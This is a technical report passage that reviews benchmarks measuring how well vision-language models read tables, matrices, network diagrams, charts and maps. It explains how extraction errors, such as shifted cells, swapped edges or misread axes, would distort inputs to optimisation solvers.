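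Difficult layouts lower the scores of specialised systems too. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and MinerU2.5-Pro, two models built for reading documents, had TEDS scores of 94.8% and 93.4% on the popular benchmark OmniDocBench, but 81.9% and 85.0% on a new set of 916 difficult real tables (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, *From Diagnosis to Correction*, August 2026). Recurring failures included missing content, misaligned rows and columns, duplicated output and wrongly merged cells. Xiao and colleagues chose the tables by looking for places where these two models and two others failed, so the scores show where extraction fails but are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary work.

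Xiao and colleagues report more encouraging results for large tables. On 51 of these, the specialised model MinerU2.5-Pro scored 86.7%, while Qwen3.5-397B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, scored 92.3%. They then used Qwen to supervise MinerU2.5-Pro. Qwen split large tables at safe boundaries, sharpened faint structure, compared a rendering of each result with the original image and corrected mismatches. This raised MinerU2.5-Pro's score to 92.7% on the large tables, but only from 85.0% to 86.2% on the whole set. Splitting helps when a table is too big to read in one pass, but does much less when the table's structure is unclear.

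### Matrices

A matrix has simpler headings than most business tables, but the meaning of each entry depends even more on its position. An adjacency matrix, for example, represents a graph as a square grid with the same nodes along the top and down the side. A 1 means the row's node connects to the column's node, and a 0 means it doesn't. Numbers such as capacities can replace the 1s.

Written this way, the four-node network from earlier in the report has these entries:

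| From \ to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 5 | 4 | |
| B | | | | 3 |
| C | | | | 6 |
| D | | | | |

If the model skips the empty first cell of row A, the 5 and 4 shift one column left. The capacity of A→B becomes 4, the arrow A→C disappears, and the 5 becomes a meaningless arrow from A to itself. The maximum flow drops from 7 to 3, although the model has again read every digit correctly. Sparse matrices are mostly empty cells, so they offer many chances for this mistake. Printing a 0 in each empty cell should make it less likely.

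The closest measurement for adjacency matrices comes from *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026), which includes 40 images of grids whose cells take one of two values. A model labelled 3.8 Flash transcribed all 40 exactly from clean images and at least 39 under each kind of damage tested, including blur, heavy compression and a tilted perspective. That is far better than Gemini 3 Flash did on Grid2Matrix, but the two tests use different grids, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model. Real adjacency matrices also have node names along two sides, and a model that reads every cell correctly could still match a cell to the wrong pair of nodes.

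### The same table as an image and as text

A table in an image often also exists as a spreadsheet or web page, so someone has to decide which version to give the model. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 629 tables in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language), made an image from each version, and asked the same 700 questions about the text and the images.

The gap between text and image input was small for the strongest models. Averaged over the three formats, GPT-5.2 answered 57.6% of questions correctly from text and 55.1% from images, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.4% from text and 65.3% from images. Among open models, Gemma 3 27B did 7 points better with text, and InternVL3.5 14B did about 2 points better with images. GPT-5.2's gap may partly reflect how Ahsan and colleagues chose the questions. They classed a question as hard if GPT-5.2 and Gemini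 3 Flash got at most half of their answers right from images, and they made half of the test from hard questions. This selection tends to lower those two models' image scores.

A question about a table may require only a few cells, but an optimisation problem needs all of them. Two other parts of TABVERSE are closer to this task. In one, the model had to return a row or column given its number. Given images, GPT-5.2 returned the right column at least 93% of the time but the right row at most 5% of the time. Much of this gap probably comes from the numbering, which started at 0 and left out the header. Ahsan and colleagues found that models often took the header for the first row. Row retrieval was also difficult when the tables were given as text. Counting the header as a row is an off-by-one error like the knapsack slip, and a program that looks up weights by item name avoids such errors.

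In the other part, models rebuilt the whole table from its image. GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 out of 1 for cell content when it wrote HTML from an image rendered from HTML, but 0.78 when it wrote LaTeX from the same image. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.94 in Markdown but 0.05 in HTML, because only 6% of its HTML outputs were usable. It could evidently read these tables but usually failed to write them as usable HTML. Anyone who tests a model in only one output format may confuse failures to read a table with failures to write it.

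Text has a clearer advantage for technical and very large tables. In *TeleTables* (2026), which uses tables from telecommunications, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. Giving the model both formats recovered most of the loss. HTML worked best for most models, probably because it marks how nested cells relate. Markdown came close with 42% fewer tokens. *RealHiTBench* (2025), which tests tables with nested headings, also found that models did worse with images than with text. Some of its largest tables didn't fit into a readable image.

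Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, separated the effect of table size from the effect of question type. Their 1,600 questions are split equally between small and large tables, and between looking up one value and reasoning from several. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2-VL-72B, a 2024 model, answered correctly.

| Table and question | Text | Image | Both |
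|---|---|---|---|
| Small, look-up | 88.1 | 87.7 | 89.4 |
| Small, reasoning | 60.7 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| Large, look-up | 78.9 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Large, reasoning | 46.8 | 46.5 | 51.5 |

The image alone helped with reasoning about small tables but slightly hurt look-ups in large ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that images beat text for this model in every setting, but they compare it with Qwen2-72B, a separate language model that can't accept images. When the comparison stays within the same model, as in the table, images have an advantage in only one setting. For six smaller models, text was clearly better for large tables. Copying instance data resembles a long series of look-ups, so these results favour text for large tables, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

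Most such comparisons can't show the main benefit of an image, which is preserving information that the text version has lost. Ahsan and colleagues made their images from the text, so the images contained nothing extra. *TABLET* (2025) criticises earlier datasets for the same practice, because redrawing a table from its text discards the original colours, ruling lines and merged cells. If a staff rota marks unavailable shifts only with grey shading, exporting it as CSV (plain values separated by commas) removes that constraint without warning. For such a table, the safest input is probably the export for the numbers and the original image for everything the export leaves out.

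## Reading network diagrams and flowcharts

An adjacency matrix records an arrow by the position of a cell, whereas a node-link diagram shows it as a line that the model has to follow from one end to the other. This is easy enough in the four-node network, where no arrows need to cross, but a diagram of a pipeline or a telephone network may contain dozens of lines that cross, bend and merge.

### From lines to a list of edges

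The solver needs a list of edges, each with a source, a target and a label, such as (B, D, 3). To produce this list, a model has to find the nodes and read their names, work out which two nodes each line joins, determine the direction from the arrowhead, and match every printed number to its line.

Finding the nodes is the easiest of these steps. When Yoshida and colleagues probed the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL 8B, they could read information about single nodes accurately, but their accuracy on relationships between nodes stayed near chance. Moving the nodes or enlarging the graphs from five nodes to seven gave similar results. The direction signal they found elsewhere in the model therefore seems to form later, in the language model. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) removed the lines and printed each edge on its own card. Four small open models read every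 field correctly on 16,000 cards. A single card is a much simpler image than a full diagram, but the result suggests that printed names and costs are not the main obstacle.

Errors at crossings can be hard to detect. Suppose one arrow runs from P to S and another from Q to R, and they cross. A model that switches lines at the crossing reports P→R and Q→S. Every node still has the same number of arrows entering and leaving it, so counting them doesn't reveal the mistake. *VisAdj* (Xie and Tong, 2026) describes false shortcuts at crossings and missed long edges as typical errors of earlier programs for converting images to graphs. Some of those programs looked for edges only between nearby nodes.

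Bends and shared segments also create ambiguity. When a line bends, its initial direction no longer shows where it ends. In a flowchart, one line may leave a decision box and split into several arrows, or several lines may merge before a single arrowhead. The model then has to report every edge that uses the shared segment, without adding an edge between two boxes just because their lines share it.

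Arrowheads and labels are small and easy to misplace. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads maintenance flowcharts from a Dutch factory. The arrowheads it missed tended to be tiny or partly hidden by other lines. The program matched "yes" and "no" labels to arrows mainly by distance, and gave the right label, or correctly gave none, to 73.8% of the arrows it found.

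Either kind of mistake changes the answer to the four-node problem. If the model reverses B→D, nothing can reach D through B, and the maximum flow drops from 7 to 4. If it keeps all four arrows but swaps the labels 3 and 6, the maximum flow rises to 8, which the real network can't carry.

### Scoring edges

Most studies score the recovered edges by precision and recall. Let $TP$ be the number of correct edges, $FP$ the number of invented edges and $FN$ the number of missed edges. Then

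$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of reported edges that are real, recall $R$ is the share of real edges that the model reported, and edge F1 combines the two.

If a diagram has 20 edges and a model outputs 20, of which 18 are correct and 2 are not in the diagram, it has also missed 2. Precision and recall are both 18/20, so edge F1 is 0.9. Confusing two edges at a single crossing can produce this score.

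The specification is wrong even though the score sounds good. Suppose plant P can supply 10 units and plant Q can supply 4, while customer S needs 10 and customer R needs 4. In the true network, P serves S and Q serves R. In the misread one, Q has to serve S and P has to serve R. If those nodes have no other connections, the solver reports that no plan exists, because Q can't supply the 10 units S needs. If both plants could supply 10 units, the solver would return a plan that ships everything along two links that don't exist.

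Edge F1 weights invented and missed edges equally, but they affect an optimisation problem differently. In a routing problem, each edge is a road the solver may use, so it will use an invented road whenever that shortens the route. A missed road usually leaves a plan that works but is longer than necessary. In a scheduling problem, an arrow may mean that one job must finish before another starts. An invented arrow then causes needless delay, while a missed one can produce a schedule that nobody can carry out.

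### The early flowchart results

The dataset in *FlowLearn* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 13,858 flowcharts, 3,858 from scientific papers and 10,000 from a generator. Pan and colleagues scored edges only on generated flowcharts with three to ten nodes. They used 2,000 of these for most models, but only 100 each for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4V and Step-1V, to save money. Gil de Avalle and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that edge F1 stayed below 0.30 for every model, but they give its size as 13,858 flowcharts.

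Claude 3 Opus had the highest edge F1, at 0.30, followed by Gemini Pro Vision at 0.25 and GPT-4V at 0.22. Claude's node score was 0.94, so it read the boxes well but usually failed to connect them. Four open models scored close to zero on edges, partly because they didn't write Mermaid, the diagram language that the test required. These models were available in early 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

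FlowExtract traces lines with conventional image processing instead of a vision-language model. A small network detects the boxes and arrowheads, and text-recognition software reads the words. The image-processing step then follows the line back from each arrowhead until it reaches a box. On seven test diagrams, FlowExtract identified edges with 85.5% precision and 54.6% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Qwen2-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, two small models from 2024, scored 10.7% and 1.5% on edges.

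The program proposes an edge only where it has found an arrowhead, which explains the high precision and low recall. Gil de Avalle and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that human checkers find it easier to add missing edges than to notice plausible false ones. This makes sense if someone will check the result, but otherwise a graph missing nearly half its edges is of little use to a solver, even if the rest are reliable.

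### Current models on generated diagrams

*Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) reports much larger tests. Knossos is a set of 19,200 generated diagrams, 18,000 for training and 1,200 for testing. A program creates each graph, then chooses positions, routes the lines and draws the picture, so the correct edges are known exactly. Ariadne is a method for training small models to read such diagrams. The table gives edge F1 as a percentage. The Ariadne results are for a model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

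| Type of diagram | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained on Knossos | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food webs | 16.8 | 54.7 | 61.9 | 27.5 | 87.2 |
| Computer networks | 43.3 | 51.1 | 91.0 | 47.0 | 93.5 |
| Workflows | 46.8 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 59.9 | 95.5 |
| Natural processes | 43.1 | 96.5 | 89.6 | 49.5 | 97.8 |
| Circuits | 30.5 | 56.9 | 77.0 | 31.6 | 86.4 |
| Route maps | 67.0 | 77.5 | 86.6 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
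| Average | 41.2 | 70.4 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 91.6 |

GPT-5.6 read the diagrams without special training or separate steps and scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both identified nodes with few errors, reaching node F1 scores of 96.8% and 97.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these two models, so the best current models may do better.

The average Knossos diagram has about 23 edges. At that size, Ariadne's 91.6% corresponds to about two missing and two extra edges, and GPT-5.6's 81.1% to about four of each. Few graphs with that many errors would give a solver the right problem.

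Claude Opus 5's low score on computer networks may partly reflect the scoring rules. Knossos records a line without an arrowhead as two edges, one in each direction. A model that reads every such line correctly but reports it as only one edge has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for an edge F1 of 67%. The convention also matters when solving the problem, because most flow formulations need two directed edges for a cable that carries traffic both ways.

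GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% on simple diagrams, 84.9% on medium ones and 76.8% on difficult ones. Difficult diagrams have more nodes, edges and crossings, so the drop can't be attributed to crossings alone. On route maps, GPT-5.6 scored 86.7% whether the links were all one-way or all two-way. This contrasts with the near-random answers about direction that Yoshida and colleagues got from Qwen3-VL 8B, and suggests that larger models have largely overcome that weakness, at least on clean drawings.

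### Dividing the work into steps

Ariadne first asks the model for a complete list of nodes. It then asks only for the edges leaving about three nodes at a time, and those edges can end at any node. Ordinary software merges the answers. Each answer is short, which should help if models lose their place in long outputs, as they seemed to when writing out coloured grids.

Guo and colleagues trained the node reader and the edge reader separately. For each, they kept the original model's weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the correct answers for the 18,000 training diagrams. They also trained a third adapter to mark five points along each line. These points show a human checker the model's predicted path for each edge but don't change the extracted graph.

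Most of Ariadne's gain comes from training. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.1% when it wrote the whole graph at once. Training it on Knossos to do the same task raised its score to 80.0%, and dividing the task into steps raised it to 91.6%. Without the training, the steps added only about three points.

For GPT-5.6, the steps lowered edge F1 from 81.1% to 77.1%. They also raised the cost per image from about 5 cents to 15 cents on a sample of 30 diagrams. F1 may have fallen because a strong model benefits from considering all the edges together, for example when deciding which node each of two crossing lines belongs to.

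The same research group had reported a larger benefit from steps with an older model. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAgent*, published in August, described a system that relies on prompts and needs no training. It works as follows:

1. Software cuts the diagram into regions and reads the text, and GPT-4o summarises the shapes and line ends in each region.
2. The model classifies the whole figure, including whether its links run one way or both ways.
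3. It makes a single list of nodes and discards text, such as a title, that isn't a node.
4. It takes each node in turn and lists the edges that leave it.
5. A final check removes edges to unknown nodes and enforces consistent directions, without looking at the image again.

TopoAgent was tested on TopoBench-180, a set of 180 diagrams taken mostly from public sources, with graphs that people checked and corrected. The 54 web-style diagrams, such as food webs, mainly have directed arrows. The 126 network-style diagrams mostly show computer networks or other systems with two-way links. TopoAgent's edge F1 was 45.8% on the web-style diagrams and 58.1% on the network-style diagrams, compared with 32.8% and 53.5% for GPT-4o reading the diagrams directly.

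Guo and colleagues also removed one step at a time. Removing the node-by-node questions lowered edge F1 by 6.4 points on web-style diagrams and 8.8 on network-style ones, mostly because the system missed more edges. Removing the final check lowered it by 6.9 and 7.4 points, respectively. Removing figure classification barely changed the score on web-style diagrams but lowered it by 5.5 points on network-style ones.

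The final check relies on assumptions that a planning problem may not satisfy. It requires a connected graph and removes detached fragments, so it could delete a separate depot and its customers. It also applies one direction setting to the whole figure, which doesn't suit a street map with both one-way and two-way roads. Because it never rechecks the image, it can't recover an ordinary connection that the earlier steps missed in both directions.

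### Performance on outside diagrams

Ariadne leads on Knossos partly because its training and test diagrams come from the same generator, with the same 310 kinds of node and the same rules for building graphs. TopoBench-180 tests performance on unfamiliar diagrams. Guo and colleagues ran newer models on 162 of its diagrams, leaving out 16 that weren't public and two with faulty records. The table shows edge F1 as a percentage.

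| Model or system | Web-style | Network-style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| TopoAgent | 45.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Ariadne, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6 | 53.2 |
| Ariadne, built on GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.4 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 80.3 | 68.7 |

On network diagrams and flowcharts, GPT-5.6 clearly outperforms both versions of Ariadne. The Qwen version scores much higher than the Qwen model it was trained from on web-style diagrams, but only 3.4 points higher on network-style ones. The general models' high web-style scores may be inflated, because many of those diagrams come from AI2D, a public collection of school science diagrams from 2016 that the models could have seen in training.

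Missing or misnamed nodes explain a good part of Ariadne's errors on outside diagrams. Training on Knossos lowered the node reader's average F1 on these diagrams to 85.8%, from 92.2% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. When Guo and colleagues took the node list from the original model and kept the trained edge reader, average edge F1 rose from 60.9% to 67.3%. With the correct node list, it reached 78.2%, so the edge reader still made many mistakes when it had the right nodes.

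### The same graph in different layouts

Didimo, Montecchiani and Piselli (2025), in *Graph Drawing for LLMs*, tested the effect of layout by drawing the same graphs with straight lines and with only horizontal and vertical segments, known as an orthogonal drawing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions about both versions. For finding the shortest path between two nodes, the average score was 0.59 out of 1 with straight-line drawings and 0.76 with orthogonal ones. For finding the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other, it was 0.84 with straight-line drawings and 0.73 with orthogonal ones.

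Bends are therefore not always harmful. Didimo and colleagues suggest that right angles help readers follow paths by keeping lines distinct where they meet or cross. Their straight-line drawings came from an algorithm that tends to place closely connected nodes together, which makes groups easier to see. Extracting an edge list is more like following paths than seeing groups, so the path-following result is probably more relevant to a solver.

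They also improved the straight-line drawings of 28 graphs by hand to reduce crossings and make the drawings more symmetrical. The average shortest-path score rose modestly, from 0.52 to 0.58. Several features of the drawings changed together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing crossings.

These scores combine reading with reasoning, and the models may have lost points on either. Dai and colleagues' experiment with edge cards shows how much errors in reasoning can lower a score. The models read every card perfectly in isolation, but found the cheapest path in only 13% to 43% of cases when one image contained 16 cards. Since a solver would do the reasoning, a test of how layout affects extraction would have to score the extracted edges directly.

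Other work confirms that layout matters but doesn't settle which layout is best for extraction. *FlowVQA* (2024) turned flowcharts upside down and found that both commercial and open models had a directional bias. The survey *When Vision Meets Graphs* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, VisGraphVar, in which layout changes, style changes and overlapping nodes had large effects on accuracy. In *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026), adding a picture to a text description of a graph raised F1 by 2.40 points with a hierarchical layout, by 0.87 with an unstructured one, and not at all with the layout from a common software library.

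If software can redraw a graph, the graph's data is usually available too, and exporting it is a better option. Findings about layout are more useful for designing diagram templates and judging how far to trust a reading of an old drawing.

### Exact graphs and edge weights

As with tables, an average score doesn't show how often a model recovers a whole graph. GPT-5.6's 94.4% on simple Knossos diagrams is about what a model would score by missing one edge in every ten-edge diagram, but it could also come from mostly perfect readings and a few poor ones.

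Xie and Tong's program recovered the complete structure of 73.0% of generated test graphs, compared with 53.8% for an earlier program called Any2Graph. Their program predicts each edge using other edges that share a node with it, which makes it less likely to accept an edge that fits badly with its neighbours. But it is a specialised network, not a vision-language model, and it handles only graphs without directions or weights. The score also measures only whether the predicted and true graphs have the same shape, while a solver also needs the depot to be identified.

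FlowLearn, FlowExtract, TopoBench-180 and Knossos don't score numerical edge weights. Knossos comes closest, with a stricter F1 that also requires the correct link type, as shown in the diagram's legend. Averaged over the three kinds of diagram with such legends, GPT-5.6 scored 84.0% on this measure and 84.4% for edges alone, so it nearly always got the type right once it had found an edge. Copying a capacity is harder in one respect, because the number may sit between two lines and could belong to either.

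Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved about two-thirds of the network problems in MM-OptBench. This is indirect evidence that it can read weights, because it must usually have read the capacities and costs that affected the optimum.

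## Reading maps, charts, schedules and dashboards

In tables and network diagrams, the numbers are usually printed, and position only determines what each number belongs to. On an unlabelled chart, a map or a timeline, a position or length can itself represent a number. A model then has to measure as well as read, and image resolution limits the precision of the measurement.

### Measuring against an axis

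When a chart prints a value beside every bar or point, extracting the data is much like copying a table. Otherwise the model has to compare each mark with the axis. Take two labelled ticks with values $v_0$ and $v_1$ at pixel heights $y_0$ and $y_1$. On an ordinary linear axis, a mark at height $y$ has the value

$$v = v_0 + \frac{y - y_0}{y_1 - y_0}\,(v_1 - v_0).$$

Suppose the axis of a chart of electricity demand runs from 0 to 500 megawatts (MW) over 400 pixels, so each pixel represents 500/400 = 1.25 MW. Demands of 347 MW and 348 MW correspond to bars 277.6 and 278.4 pixels tall. If the plotting software rounds to whole pixels, both bars are 278 pixels tall and the two images are identical. The best estimate is 278 × 1.25 = 347.5 MW, give or take 0.625 MW. Recovering the exact value requires outside knowledge, such as knowing that the operator records demand in steps of 5 MW.

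Some plotting software shades the pixels at the edge of a bar instead of rounding to a whole pixel, and a program could use the shading to estimate the bar's height to a fraction of a pixel. Compression and scaling tend to blur that shading. Scaling also leaves fewer pixels along the axis, so each pixel covers more megawatts. If this chart is part of a dashboard captured at 3840×2160 pixels, its axis is about 268 pixels tall (1.86 MW per pixel) after scaling for a current Claude model, and about 152 pixels tall (3.3 MW per pixel) for an older one.

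Most tests accept an answer within some percentage of the true value, which makes them much stricter for short bars than for tall ones. A 5% tolerance allows an error of 20 MW at 400 MW, or 16 pixels on the original chart, but only 0.5 MW at 10 MW, which is less than half a pixel.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. If 400 pixels cover the range from 1 to 1,000, moving up one pixel multiplies the value by about 1.017. A ten-pixel error changes the value by about 19% anywhere on the axis.

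### How accurately models read charts

Models extract chart data much more accurately when the values are printed on the chart. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, drew 50 charts with and without printed values and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, fill in the data table for each. Its average error was 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without. On a separate set of 200 charts, the model laid out the rows, columns and headings correctly 97% of the time. For ordinary charts, the values are evidently harder to recover than the table's structure.

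The more recent *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately models read values that are not printed on a figure. Its 1,119 questions cover figures from biology preprints whose authors also published the underlying data. Each question asks for one value, such as the height of a bar, and the published data supply the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of answers within each tolerance for six of the 16 models.

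| Model | Within 2% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 57.7 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.2 | 62.5 |

Even the best of these models gave answers outside the 2% tolerance on about a quarter of the questions, although the questions favoured large, uncrowded marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on half of them, and its preview version was one of the two top models on MM-OptBench.

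The figures usually contained enough detail for a more accurate reading. Human reviewers checked the questions with WebPlotDigitizer, a program in which a person marks the axes and clicks on each point. Their first readings were within 2% of the reference answer for about 96% of the questions in the final benchmark. That rate is somewhat inflated because a question could be dropped if a reviewer disagreed with the reference answer, but the models still scored far lower.

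One common mistake was to report the nearest labelled tick. In a bar chart with labels from 0 to 4, one bar had a value of 4.99 and clearly extended past the last label. Eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. Models also misread logarithmic axes. One answered 300 where the true value was 252.59, an error of 19%. These examples come from failures that Zhang and colleagues selected by hand, so they show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

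The choice of tolerance can also change how two models compare. In *PlotPick*, Carstensen (2026) scored models on 529 computer-generated charts at several tolerances. Loosening the tolerance from 1% to 10% raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 40.4% to 75.4%, but raised that of Gemini 3 Flash only from 82.8% to 90.1%. The gap between them shrank from 42.4 to 14.7 percentage points, so the choice of model matters more to a user who needs precise values than to one who needs rough estimates.

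Carstensen's scores don't measure whether a model assigns values to the right series. A model that reads two lines perfectly but swaps their names can still score 100%. If the lines show demand in two cities, the solver will allocate to each city the supply that the other needs.

### Whole charts and long outputs

Reading one value is easier than recovering a whole chart. For *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) generated 1,000 charts from World Bank data without printing the values on them. These charts have on average seven times as many data points as those in ChartQA, a popular older benchmark. The score works like an F1 for table entries. An entry needs the right headings, and a value more than 10% off gets no credit.

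| Model | ChartQA | World Bank charts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 |

The three models score almost the same on ChartQA, where many charts have their values printed on them, but differ by more than 36 points on the dense charts. All three have since been replaced, but the comparison is still a good reason to distrust a chart score that comes only from simple charts.

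Berkane and colleagues also read each chart several times with the same model and took the median for every cell. This raised the score of ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash from 35.1 to 43.2 on the World Bank charts, and that of Qwen3-VL from 52.9 to 56.2. The median removes scattered errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, such as choosing the nearest tick.

Accuracy also falls as the output gets longer. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, had five models list the points in dense scatter plots. They counted a point as correct if its distance from a real one was within 2% of the axis range, which would be 10 MW on the demand axis. On generated charts, where the true position of every point is known, every model's precision was 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points lower in the last quarter of its output than in the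 first.

Goel and colleagues found that models read the same points on a chart less precisely when they write them late. Models write points from left to right, so the researchers mirrored the charts, which put the points formerly written last first and separated the effect of writing order from any difficulty in reading the right side. On charts with a single series, precision was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when the model wrote the points late. The effect appeared in all five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. It resembles the loss of accuracy towards the end of the coloured grids in Grid2Matrix.

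Some of the late output had little connection with the image. Models copied an earlier series, invented evenly spaced grids, or placed points in areas that Goel and colleagues had deliberately left blank. This output was still correctly formatted, so a format checker would accept it. Splitting the charts into tiles raised the share of real points found from 48% to 67%, but precision fell again within each tile.

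He and colleagues found almost no difference between asking for one value at a time (7.4% average error) and asking for the whole table (7.2%). Their charts were much smaller, so the two results are compatible. Splitting up the task seems to matter mainly when the output contains hundreds of values.

Charts from professional practice are harder still. For *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 100 questions about charts such as survival curves, price charts and contour maps, and set an acceptable range for each estimated value. The range for a wind-speed map might be 140 to 150 miles per hour, while a finely ruled growth chart allows an error of only half a centimetre. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, answered correctly in 45.0% of attempts, and Claude Fable 5 in 34.8%. These scores are a poor guide to performance on typical charts, because *Chartography*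 includes only questions that at least one leading model had failed, and many also require professional knowledge. Setting a separate range for each chart is still worth copying, because it accounts for how precisely the image can be read.

The same survey of benchmarks reports a best score of 65% on ParseBench's chart test for business documents as of July 2026. By default, the test accepts values within 1% of the correct value.

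Models do better when they can run software on the image. Zhang and colleagues gave 500 reworded questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5. Given the figures and text of each paper, the agent came within 5% of the correct value on 90.0% of the questions. It typically enlarged the relevant part of the figure and measured pixel positions with code, and each question cost $0.41 on average. The agent did better with the original data tables in place of the figures, answering 97.4% of the questions correctly at $0.11 each. Among accepted answers, the median error was 0.39% from figures and 0.001% from tables.

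### Maps

A routing problem needs the distance or travel time $d_{ij}$ between every pair of locations $i$ and $j$. A location problem, such as deciding where to put ambulance stations, often needs a coverage table instead, in which $a_{ij} = 1$ if a station at $i$ can serve district $j$ and 0 otherwise. Both may need a list of permitted connections, because roads can be closed, one-way or too narrow for a truck.

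To get distances from a map, a model has to locate each marker, match it to its name, and use the scale to convert pixels to metres. On a map 1,024 pixels wide that covers one kilometre, a pixel is about one metre. An error of three pixels makes almost no difference to a delivery route, but it can change a coverage table. If a station covers everything within 500 metres in a straight line, and the model places a district 501 metres away instead of 498, the table will wrongly show the district as uncovered, and the solver may add another station to serve it.

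Problems often call for road distance rather than straight-line distance. Two addresses on opposite banks of a river may be 100 metres apart in a straight line but three kilometres apart by road. To find road distances, the model has to recover the street network as a graph and then attach a length to each segment. Crossings and arrowheads cause the same difficulties here as in node-link diagrams.

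Most map tests score a route rather than the extracted data, so their scores combine reading with planning, which a solver would do.

In *MapReason-OSM*, Venkatanarayanan and Isaac (2026) try to separate the two abilities. Their 6,000 problems use street maps of ten American city centres, drawn from the public database OpenStreetMap. Software checks each answer against the actual street graph, which the models never see, to determine whether it follows real streets, obeys the arrows and closures, and is the best possible. The seven models tested could generally read the maps and find simple routes, but even the strongest were close to chance at choosing the site with the smallest total road distance to a set of customers.

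The site-selection result doesn't fully support Venkatanarayanan and Isaac's conclusion that models can be trusted to read a labelled map but not to optimise over its roads. The models never had to write out the street network, so they may have failed because they misread the roads' lengths or connections. The benchmark also leaves out every case in which the site nearest in a straight line is the right answer. A model that relied on straight-line distance would therefore get every problem in the benchmark wrong, though it might do reasonably well in an ordinary city.

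One task in the same benchmark requires the model to list every site within a given road distance of a starting point. This is closer to what a solver needs, because the list amounts to one row of a coverage table. Each map appears at two zoom levels with the same markers visible. Models often changed their answers between the two, although the correct answer was the same.

### Transit maps and the role of memory

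Transit maps simplify geography, so they can't be used to measure distances, but they show which stations connect. *ReasonMap* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find routes on maps of 30 cities. Any valid route counted, even if it wasn't the shortest. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 63.0% on the shorter form of the question, compared with 41.2% for GPT-4o and 26.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These scores give harder maps and questions more weight. A frequent error was to mistake one line for another with a similar colour or a neighbouring path. Image size may have contributed, because the maps average 5,839×5,449 pixels, and their longer side is more than twice the maximum that even current Claude models accept.

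These scores partly reflect what the models already knew about the cities. When Feng and colleagues asked the same questions without the maps, a reasoning version of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 still scored 21.5%, down from 43.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 26.7% to 16.4%. The smallest model in this comparison did slightly better without the maps.

A company's private pipeline network won't be in any training data, so a model's score on maps of famous cities, which it may remember, could overstate how well it would read one of that network. A model that remembers the usual network may also report a connection that the map shows is closed this month. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gives a few examples that suggest models rely on memory. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly listed the stations of a line on a map of Los Angeles, but they and four other reasoning models all failed on a line of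 an invented metro. GPT-5.4 did succeed on another invented map, so memory doesn't fully explain the results.

*MapTab* (Shang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results and includes a human comparison. It uses metro maps from 160 cities and simpler maps of 168 tourist attractions. In one version of the task, the model must find the best route from the map alone. In another, it also receives a table of attributes, such as time and price, to weigh in choosing the route. The scores are the percentage of routes that exactly matched a best one. Both models ran without an extended reasoning mode.

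| | Metro, map only | Metro, map and table | Tourist site, map only | Tourist site, map and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 43.6 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.2 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 58.9 |
| People | 85.1 | 62.2 | 91.7 | 72.8 |

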